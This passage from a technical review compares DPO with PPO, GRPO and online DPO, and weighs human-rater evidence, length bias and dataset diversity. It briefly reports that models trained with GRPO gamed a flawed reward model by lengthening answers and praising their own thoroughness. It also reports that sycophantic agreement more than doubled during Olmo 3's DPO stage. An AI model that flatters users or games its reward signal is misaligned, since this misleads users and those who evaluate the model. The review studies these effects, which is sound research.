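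Zephyr's training provides some indirect support. When Tunstall and colleagues continued SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 85.7% to 78.5%. The same responses were useful in DPO, which paired them with worse ones.

### DPO and reward models on the same small dataset

None of these experiments compares DPO with a reward-model method at several small dataset sizes with repeated seeds. The claim that DPO is more stable on small datasets therefore rests on theory and on results for DPO alone.

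Qi and colleagues come closest to comparing DPO with separate reward models on small datasets, because they trained both on the same subsets. When they cut the data to a random tenth, the reward models lost between 1.3 and 6.2 points of accuracy, while the DPO models lost at most 1.3 points of win rate and in one case gained. This could mean that DPO needs less data. But the reward models were smaller, accuracy and win rate aren't comparable, and nobody used those reward models to train a policy. In Shi and colleagues' small experiment, separate reward models did better, but the experiment measured only how well each method ranked responses, not the text that a trained model would write.

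A direct test would draw several random sets of each size, perhaps 250, 1,000 and 4,000 pairs, from one large pool. On each set, the experimenters would train two policies from the same SFT model, one with DPO and one with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and put equal effort into tuning both. Comparing sets of the same size would show how much the result depends on which pairs are in the set, which rerunning the training on a single set with different seeds can't show.

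## DPO against reinforcement learning, in experiments and in released models

The 2023 paper found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO. Most controlled comparisons since then have found that ordinary DPO, which trains on a fixed set of responses, does worse than well-tuned reinforcement learning. Much of the gap closes when researchers keep the DPO loss but train on fresh responses from the current policy, which suggests that the loss matters less than where the responses come from.

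### The comparisons in the 2023 paper

The most controlled test used movie reviews. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They made 22 training runs across all methods, using four values of $\beta$ for DPO and four target KL divergences for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. At any given KL divergence, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO used the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model.

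A bad reward model can't explain that last result, because PPO had exact rewards. It also had the same objective as DPO, so it must have failed to find the best policy. In this experiment, DPO optimised the objective better than the two PPO implementations tested. The classifier's labels were perfectly consistent, unlike those of people, who often disagree.

On Reddit summaries, DPO won 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries, while PPO, starting from the same SFT model, won 57% at its best sampling temperature. This lead is small. With 500 test posts, for example, its standard error would be about 3 points. Rafailov and colleagues had hardly tuned $\beta$, so DPO might have done even better, but later work showed that tuning can also improve PPO a lot.

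The same two models then summarised news articles without further training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. DPO therefore did at least as well on a new kind of text, although PPO had trained on additional Reddit prompts. But both tests used the same two models, so a flaw in the PPO run would have affected both results.

The DPO paper has no real comparison with PPO on dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model. As a substitute, they sampled 128 responses per question from the SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did at least as well with only one response per question.

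Best-of-128 sampling roughly shows what a reward model can achieve without PPO's training problems. However, its KL divergence from the SFT model can't exceed log 128 − 127/128, or about 3.9, so it can't approximate a PPO policy that has moved further from the SFT model. The dialogue result supports the claim that DPO works, but not that it works better than PPO.

### PPO with better settings

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with more effort on PPO. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models for dialogue and safety, and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model for programming. They also tested repeated DPO, in which each round used new responses labelled by a reward model or, for programs, by test cases.

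| Task | SFT | DPO | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless dialogues, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO also did better when GPT-4 compared the dialogue models directly. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, with the rest ties. PPO's lead over repeated DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

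In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO from the same starting model. DPO reached 95.8% only after they added SFT on safe responses and removed pairs whose two responses had the same safety label. Even the repeated version of DPO was much less helpful than PPO, according to the dataset's official evaluation model. The safety rate alone would have been misleading, because a model can become safer by giving less useful answers.

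DPO's score of zero on CodeContests looks more like a failed run than a limit of the method. The model produced meaningless code after one pass through pairs of correct and incorrect programs. Two programs for the same problem often have a lot in common, and Razin and colleagues found that preferred responses become less likely when the paired responses are similar. This is a plausible cause of the failure, though Xu and colleagues did not test it.

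The failure of repeated DPO on APPS is harder to dismiss, because this training used test results from the model's own programs. But when all five of the model's attempts at a problem failed, as they often did, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Many pairs therefore still contained programs unlike the model's own.

PPO needed careful settings to do well on code. With a batch size of 64, it cut the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three changes then raised the result step by step:

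- Normalising the advantages, which measure how much better a response did than the value model predicted, brought it to 38.1%.
- Larger batches brought it to 42.3%.
- Moving the reference model slowly towards the current policy brought it to 44.4%.

A developer who tried only the first version would have concluded that PPO made the model worse. On dialogue, however, even that version scored 0.706, higher than either form of DPO.

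### The effect of the data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five datasets, starting both from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model. PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO. The table gives the average score over 11 benchmarks; the SFT model averaged 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
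| Chatbot Arena 2023 (choices by website visitors) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpful and Harmless (paid labellers) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI labels) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset used to compare them, by 0.7 points on average. Changing the dataset shifted scores by more than 6 points with either method. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, its average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer with poor data therefore has more to gain from replacing it than from switching to PPO.

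By category, PPO led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness. The PPO models were much more likely to work through a problem step by step before answering, which may explain their lead in reasoning.

Improving the reward model had little effect on the policy's overall performance. Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on more data raised that model's score on a test of reward models from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's overall average fell slightly, to 61.6.

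Most of the 11 benchmarks measure correct answers or safe behaviour rather than what people prefer. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, PPO's lead was larger, at 3.4 points on average.

### Fresh responses with the same loss

PPO differs from ordinary DPO in both its loss and its data. Researchers can separate the effects of the two by using online DPO, which keeps the DPO loss but trains on the current policy's responses, ranked by a reward model or an answer checker.

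In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on real user requests, where a reward model scored the responses.

| Training | New weights for writing responses | Mathematics (Math500) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
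|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| DPO | never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO | every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO | every update | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | every update | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Online DPO roughly matched GRPO, and both clearly beat DPO on fixed responses. The fixed responses came from the same starting model and had the same kind of automatic labels, so neither a poor source of responses nor human labelling errors can explain the difference. On mathematics, refreshing the weights of the model generating responses only every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. Less frequent refreshes can reduce cost because many machines can generate responses in parallel between them.

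The chat scores probably overstate the improvement for human users. GPT-4 models judged the answers in both chat benchmarks, and the reward model gave long answers higher scores, so responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this by correcting for length when selecting the best version of each model, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for length. Training on chat alone lowered mathematics accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

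Online DPO was also less stable than the 2023 paper's description of DPO suggests, and training often diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that keeps it from turning tiny gradients into full-sized updates. On chat, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use with their settings. On mathematics, responses could collapse to very short ones if the reference model stayed fixed throughout training. Updating it along with the policy helped prevent this.

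Online DPO loses much of the original method's simplicity, because the developer again needs a reward model or an answer checker, and the policy has to generate text during training. Its remaining advantages over PPO are that it needs no value model and only two responses per update. In Lanchantin and colleagues' setup, 32 processors trained the model and another 8 generated responses.

### DPO, PPO and GRPO with the same reward model

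Bhaskar, Ye and Chen compared all three methods in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), using the same 7,500 user prompts and reward model. For DPO, they sampled eight responses to each prompt from the initial model before training, so the preference pairs came from the model's own responses but were not updated as it trained. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing, instruction following and knowledge.

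| Starting model | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning before it answers | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning before it answers | 33.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |

The order was the same in every row, and GRPO scored about 5 points higher than DPO on average. DPO still achieved roughly half of GRPO's improvement without generating any text during training.

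On IFEval, the order reversed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 70.8% after SFT, 71.2% after DPO, 62.5% after PPO and 61.2% after GRPO. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which doesn't reliably detect whether a response obeys an exact instruction such as "do not use commas". GRPO and PPO optimized its scores further than DPO did, so its errors probably affected them more.

The same pressure changed the style of the answers. After GRPO, the ordinary Llama model's responses averaged 166 more words and about seven more bullet points. The share ending with an invitation to keep chatting rose by 18 percentage points, and the share in which the model praised its own thoroughness rose by 11. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't measure these habits after DPO, so it isn't clear how much of GRPO's lead reflects them. Reinforcement learning optimises a reward model more thoroughly than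 DPO does, but this benefits users only to the extent that the reward model is right.

### Why fresh responses help without new human labels

It is not obvious why online DPO should beat ordinary DPO. If the reward model was trained on the same preference pairs, its labels on new responses add no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

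They then tested this on Reddit summaries, comparing ordinary and online DPO with the same loss and settings. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. Across three seeds, with GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO clearly beat ordinary DPO. A second pass of ordinary DPO did not close the gap, but one round of online DPO improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO.

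Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations:

- **More data.** Adding prompts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the training set for online DPO but barely changed the win rate.
- **A wider range of comparisons for the reward model.** Online DPO still improved on ordinary DPO when all the human-style comparisons came from one model's summaries.
- **Better control of the distance from the reference model.** This probably contributes, as the theorem on missing responses implies, but the gap remained although both approaches used the same form of regularisation.

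They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and online training then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. Ordinary DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the same comparisons, so it can end up with a policy that fits the comparisons but corresponds to no simple rule. This resembles Shi and colleagues' argument that a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

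Two results support this explanation. Separate reward models predicted held-out labels better than DPO's implicit rewards did. And a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. If judging summaries were as hard as writing them, the smaller model should have done worse. But the evidence comes from one task, and Swamy and colleagues present the explanation as the one that survived their tests, not as proven. The explanation also implies that fresh responses should help less on tasks where writing a good answer is about as easy as recognising one.

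### Where the ranking changes

The advantage of reinforcement learning is less consistent across model sizes and tasks. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems with shared code and data. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO, 34.0% to 32.5%. At 7 billion, DPO scored 83.9% and SFT 76.4%, but Li did not run reinforcement learning at that size.

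These differences partly reflect formatting. The 3-billion-parameter base model scored 62.9% when the grader looked for the right answer anywhere in the response, but 10.7% when it required the standard format. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the five methods that Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another.

Li also compared 20 versions of the DPO loss, each with five seeds. None did significantly better than the original after a correction for the number of comparisons. That doesn't prove they are all equally good, since one variant that merges the preference loss with SFT scored 4.1 points higher than the original, which would have counted as significant in a single comparison. SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than the original, but at 7 billion parameters it was the best method of all, with 85.8%, so a result for one model size may not hold for another.

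Li found that DPO's results vary with the random seed, despite its reputation for repeatability. A software error had hidden this variation by giving every run the same data order regardless of its seed, so repeated runs came out identical. After Li fixed the error, DPO's standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 points across the two runs at 3 billion. Other studies that use the same training software may have understated this variation.

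In industrial use, fixed responses sometimes do better. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compares methods for training a 4-billion-parameter model to interpret game searches. Ordinary DPO raised a measure of ranking quality from 42.1 to 46.0, and a version that built its pairs by comparing rewards within a group of responses raised it to 50.9. GRPO became unstable when the reward had several components. When the reward was a single score for search quality, using fixed or fresh responses made little difference. Fresh responses can help a model optimize a reliable reward, but they can also expose problems in a complicated one.

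When each response takes a long time to produce, the computation needed for reinforcement learning can be reason enough to choose DPO. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent, a model that searches for information over many steps. To avoid running such searches throughout training, its developers had the SFT model attempt each task several times in advance. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst and kept the pairs with a clear difference in score. This gave about 21,000 pairs for ordinary DPO.

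### How developers of released models use DPO

Meta chose DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation at large scale and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. This agrees with Bhaskar and colleagues' IFEval result and doesn't contradict their finding that reinforcement learning did better on open-ended chat.

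Meta made two changes to stabilise training. The first was to leave special formatting tokens, including those that mark the end of a response, out of the loss. Both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO tries to make the same token more likely in one and less likely in the other. These effects cancel on the words of a shared opening but not on an end marker, because it follows different text in each response. A model trained on these tokens may therefore stop too early or fail to stop.

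The second change added an SFT loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2. In the worked example of likelihood displacement, the preferred response's log-probability fell by 2 while the DPO loss fell by 0.38. If the SFT term uses the log-probability of the whole response, that fall adds 0.4 to the loss, so making both responses less likely no longer reduces the total. Dividing the term by the response's length would make this penalty much smaller. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from a similar term in online DPO, where the preferred responses did not become much less likely even without it.

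Length normalisation, another change to the loss, divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, as in SimPO. This stops long responses from producing large margins merely by adding up many small changes. If a policy widens the log-probability gap between two 100-token responses by 10, the change is only 0.1 per token, so a developer needs a much larger $\beta$ to get the same margin. SimPO did poorly in Li's small models and well in the larger one, so normalisation doesn't guarantee an improvement, although SimPO also differs from DPO in other ways.

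### Preference pairs without preferences

The Allen Institute for AI used DPO in its open Olmo 3 models to improve their abilities beyond what SFT can achieve, whereas earlier work saw preference training mainly as a way to match human values and preferences (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Following the delta learning hypothesis, the developers took a strong model's responses that were no longer useful for SFT and paired them with much worse ones to create a large difference in quality.

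In the preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning model, the preferred response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one fiftieth its size, so nobody has to judge which response is better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 preference dataset with 125,000 pairs of this kind, 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 from conversations with several turns.

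Researchers disagree about why such pairs work. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's performance depends mostly on the quality of the preferred responses and less on that of the rejected ones. On this view, large differences help mostly because they tend to come with better preferred responses. Olmo 3's results fit poorly with this view, since making the rejected responses worse made otherwise useless data useful for training. The quality of the preferred responses may matter most while they are still better than what the model can write, and the contrast between the two responses may matter more after that.

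*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) points out that when one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the trained model can lower its loss by learning superficial differences between the two models' responses. In tests with pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, average benchmark scores changed by between −3.0% and +1.6%. Using several models for each side of the pairs makes such differences harder to exploit.

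A recipe that works for one architecture can also fail on another. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) applied DPO with Olmo 3's reasoning pairs to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Training converged, but the model became less accurate than it had been after SFT. The same recipe did not cause this drop in a model without a router.

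They suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, which they had set up for the larger learning rates of earlier training stages. After they switched these off for the DPO stage, DPO improved helpfulness and response quality without harming reasoning.

### DPO's place in late 2026 and what its popularity can show

DPO remains common for training on fixed preference pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls it the most widely adopted method of preference-based alignment and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency. In open recipes, it is now usually one of several stages. Olmo 3 and the same institute's earlier Tülu 3 both use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program can score any number of new answers to such tasks, so the policy can keep learning from its own attempts without a fixed set of pairs.

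Developers with access to stronger models can also use distillation, which trains a model to reproduce other models' outputs. DPO overlaps with this when the preferred responses come from a stronger model, as in Olmo 3, or from several, as in UltraFeedback. Some of the improvement may then come from copying patterns in those models' outputs. In such a training recipe, DPO complements both distillation and reinforcement learning.

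DPO's popularity is only weak evidence that it aligns models well with human preferences. A team may choose it because they have little computing power, because suitable preference pairs are already public, or because a later training stage will correct some of DPO's faults. A released model also combines the effects of its pretraining, SFT data, preference pairs and any later reinforcement learning. Llama 3 and Olmo 3 differ in all of these, so comparing them can't isolate what DPO contributed. A developer would have to train the same checkpoint separately with DPO and with reinforcement learning to isolate that, then ask people to compare the results.

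Even a DPO stage that improves benchmarks can move a model away from what users need. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement, a model's tendency to side with a user when it shouldn't, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less of it than training on the pairs from a large and a small model. Nobody read and labeled the responses in the large-and-small-model pairs, so nobody could mark down an answer for being too agreeable.

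## What human raters say about DPO models, and how much they disagree

Most win rates for DPO models come from language model judges. Fewer studies use human raters, and their samples are usually small. In the 2023 paper's human study, people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's.

### The 2023 human study

Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mainly computer scientists, who were all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors. Each made 25 comparisons, and the researchers excluded one volunteer who finished late. For each comparison, raters read a Reddit post and two summaries, then chose the summary that better covered the most important points. They could also answer that they couldn't tell, which they did about 1% of the time.

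The researchers compared DPO, the SFT model, and PPO at temperature 1 (its worst setting) each with PPO at temperature 0 (its best setting). GPT-4 judged the same summaries with two different prompts.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments, without ties | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate according to people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
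| Win rate according to GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | not tested | 87% |
| Agreement between GPT-4 and a person, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement between GPT-4 and a person, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |

If the 272 judgments were independent, DPO's 58% would have a standard error of about 3 points and a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 64%. But the judgments cover only 150 pairs of summaries. Two people judged most of the pairs, and people judging the same pair tend to agree. Allowing for this widens the interval to about 51% to 65%.

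One rater's judgments may also be related, since someone who likes short summaries will keep favouring whichever model writes them. The totals suggest that 11 volunteers made all the judgments in the DPO comparison. If lasting differences in taste between raters explained even 5% of the variation in their choices, the interval would include 50%. The study is therefore good evidence that these raters found DPO's summaries no worse than PPO's, but weaker evidence that they preferred DPO's. It also tested only one PPO model.

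The volunteers never compared DPO with the SFT model directly. They chose the SFT model's summary over PPO's 43% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model they would choose DPO's over the SFT model's about 65% of the time, give or take 10 points.

Two raters agreed on 65% of the DPO comparisons. They would still have agreed on 51% if each had picked DPO at random 58% of the time. For PPO at temperature 1, they agreed on 87%, but chance alone would give 72% because raters preferred the other summary in most comparisons.

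### GPT-4 as a substitute for people

GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as often as people agreed with each other, and Rafailov and colleagues concluded that it was a reasonable proxy for human raters. The win rates support this conclusion less well, because GPT-4 with the simple prompt answered the same question as the volunteers but preferred PPO's summaries, while the volunteers preferred DPO's.

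The researchers noticed that GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so their concise prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details. This raised DPO's win rate from 47% to 54%, closer to the human figure, but GPT-4's agreement with people on individual DPO comparisons fell slightly, from 70% to 67%.

In the SFT comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people most of the time but still gave a misleading win rate. With the simple prompt, it matched human choices in 77% of comparisons, yet its judgments gave the SFT model a win rate of 27%, compared with 43% from human judgments. These figures imply that GPT-4 must have chosen PPO where a person chose SFT in about 19 or 20 of every 100 comparisons, and done the reverse in only 3 or 4. Because most of the errors favored PPO, collecting more GPT-4 judgments would not correct the win rate.

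The margin of error on an automatic win rate doesn't include error from the wording of the prompt. On the Reddit summaries, changing the prompt moved DPO's result by 7 points, while DPO led PPO by only 4 in the paper's automatic comparison. Small differences between methods may therefore depend on the wording. Large differences are more reliable, since PPO at temperature 1 came out far behind with human raters and with both prompts.

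### People judging models before and after preference training

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the largest human test of DPO covered here, in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. They started from a 72-billion-parameter SFT model and used a preference dataset of about 480,000 samples. Thirty annotators then marked answers as acceptable or incorrect on 500 to 1,000 difficult test cases in each of three areas.

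| | SFT | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 81.3% | 85.3% | 87.5% |
| Logical reasoning | 69.5% | 73.3% | 83.6% |
| Role-play | 59.1% | 57.4% | 63.6% |

SamPO is the paper's own variant of DPO, which corrects for length. Ordinary DPO improved scores in the first two areas by about 4 points each. Its small drop on role-play could be due to chance, but role-play is also the area where acceptability depends most on taste. Marking answers as acceptable doesn't show which of two acceptable answers people prefer.

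For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven experts in Islamic ethics, law and related fields spent about a year writing 2,800 SFT examples and building 5,400 preference pairs. Experts then compared the resulting models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the model trained on the SFT examples to the baseline in 51.3% of judgments, and the baseline in 14.4%.

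Adding the preference pairs made much less difference. The experts preferred the model with both kinds of training in 28.0% of judgments and the SFT model in 20.9%, and called the rest ties. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six. Each pair contained an answer the experts had curated and a model answer they had rejected, so SFT may already have taught the model much of what was in the pairs.

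DPO did better in a narrower task, paraphrase generation. For *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025), annotators ranked paraphrases from four models in 260 sets. They ranked the DPO model first in 40% or 49% of sets (the paper gives both figures) and the SFT model first in 33%. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Other human studies can't isolate DPO's contribution. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply to posts in a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, using SFT and then DPO on pairs built mostly from upvotes and downvotes. Crowdworkers rated its replies 4.36 for empathy on average, compared with 4.27 for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 2.93 for the original Reddit comments. They didn't rate the SFT model, so the higher empathy scores could have come from either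 stage.

Taken together, these studies suggest that people usually prefer a model after DPO or similar training, though by a modest and sometimes uncertain amount.

### Why DPO makes answers longer

Some of that preference may be for length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data averaged 80 tokens and dispreferred ones 76. For Reddit summaries, the averages were 38 and 35. Yet after DPO on these datasets, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers.

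The policy seems to learn that longer responses are slightly better and then extrapolate. The preference pairs contain few very long responses, so the model can't learn from them when a response is too long.

Lu and colleagues argue that the DPO loss adds a length bias of its own, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token in a response by 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the implicit reward rises by 1.0 for a 200-token response but only by 0.25 for a 50-token one. A short preferred response therefore needs larger changes per token to reach the same margin.

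To test this, they trained a 13-billion-parameter model on two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each. With DPO, the model averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks when the preferred response was always the longer one, and 40.6 when it was always the shorter one. Training on the second subset with SamPO instead raised the average to 49.7, so most of the drop came from how DPO handles length and not from poor responses.

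DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. The same 13-billion-parameter model went from 262 to 372 tokens per answer when trained on all of UltraFeedback, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed at about 420. Lu and colleagues think the Llama model's answers didn't get longer because Meta had already trained it extensively on preferences.

DPO can make replies longer whether the preference labels come from people or from a model. Kim and colleagues ran a second round of DPO on 675 pairs built from their crowdworkers' ratings, and the average reply grew from 239 to 331 words. GPT-5-nano's replies averaged 155 words and scored about as well as the longer ones from the first round, so the raters weren't simply rewarding length.

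### How much of the gain is length

GPT-4's verdicts often correlate with response length. Park and colleagues cite earlier work on 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in a response. Better models may also give more detailed answers, so the correlation doesn't measure bias directly. GPT-4 can also favour very short answers. In Lu and colleagues' test on the Helpful and Harmless data, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, and some were as short as "Sure!". GPT-4 still chose them over the SFT model's answers 79% of the time.

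The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 estimates how much answer length affected the judge's verdicts and removes that effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the ordinary win rate from 5.1% to 10.7% and the length-controlled win rate from 10.0% to 15.0%. The gains are similar, at 5.6 and 5.0 points, so longer answers explain little of DPO's improvement on this benchmark.

Researchers have also changed the loss. Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this penalty gives

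$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\text{margin} + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer than the other starts with 0.5 already added to its margin. Its weight in the first update is 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Training therefore learns less from pairs where length could explain the label and more from pairs where people chose the shorter answer.

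This kept answers close to the SFT model's length without significantly changing the win rates GPT-4 gave them. The benefit was clearer when the models compared gave equally long answers. Ordinary DPO can produce short answers if $\beta$ is large, but at the same length, the new loss with a smaller $\beta$ won close to 20% more often on dialogue and 15% more often on summaries.

SamPO instead draws the same number of tokens at random from each response and adds up only those, so a longer response no longer contributes more terms. With SamPO, the 13-billion-parameter model's answers were 9% shorter than with DPO, and its length-controlled win rate was 17.6%, compared with 15.0%. The human annotators also rated SamPO above DPO in all three areas for the 72-billion-parameter model. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a later loss that cut output length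 by 10% to 40% and also improved performance. DPO's extra length is therefore largely avoidable, and removing it tends to improve the answers.

### Whose preferences the datasets contain

Many published DPO results rely on two datasets, UltraFeedback and Helpful and Harmless. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so the labels reflect people's preferences only to the extent that GPT-4 shares them. Only 115 people labelled the Helpful and Harmless data, with one person per prompt. The released data don't identify who made each choice, so nobody can check how much the labellers differed.

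*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) allows such a check. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described their values and what they wanted from an AI system, then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

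The models' ranking depended on who rated them and what the conversation was about. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7B placed seven spots lower among participants from Asia, Mistral-7B seven spots higher among those from Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 four spots lower among Americans. Zephyr, the DPO model trained on UltraFeedback, did well in conversations on controversial topics but not in those where any subject was allowed, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

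People rated answers differently even when they had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, so different topics don't explain all the disagreement. Random variation also made the top ten models hard to tell apart in samples of only 100 people.

No model was most people's first choice. In the American sample, participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when it appeared among four answers, well above the 25% expected by chance.

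### Larger surveys

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, surveyed far more people, but only in Britain and the United States. Each of the 23,404 participants talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, then chose the better one overall and on four qualities. The study covered 28 models.

Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 but tenth among Britons over 54. Participants called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety, perhaps because ordinary conversations seldom test those qualities.

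These shifts are smaller than the largest ones in PRISM, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Kirk and colleagues sought out controversial subjects and reported the most extreme changes, while Petrova and colleagues let people choose any topic and reported averages.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked whether the available answers cover what people want. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests that reflected different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone in mourning. Preferences varied widely within each country, but 21 language models answering in English nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The values the models expressed covered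 only 41% of people.

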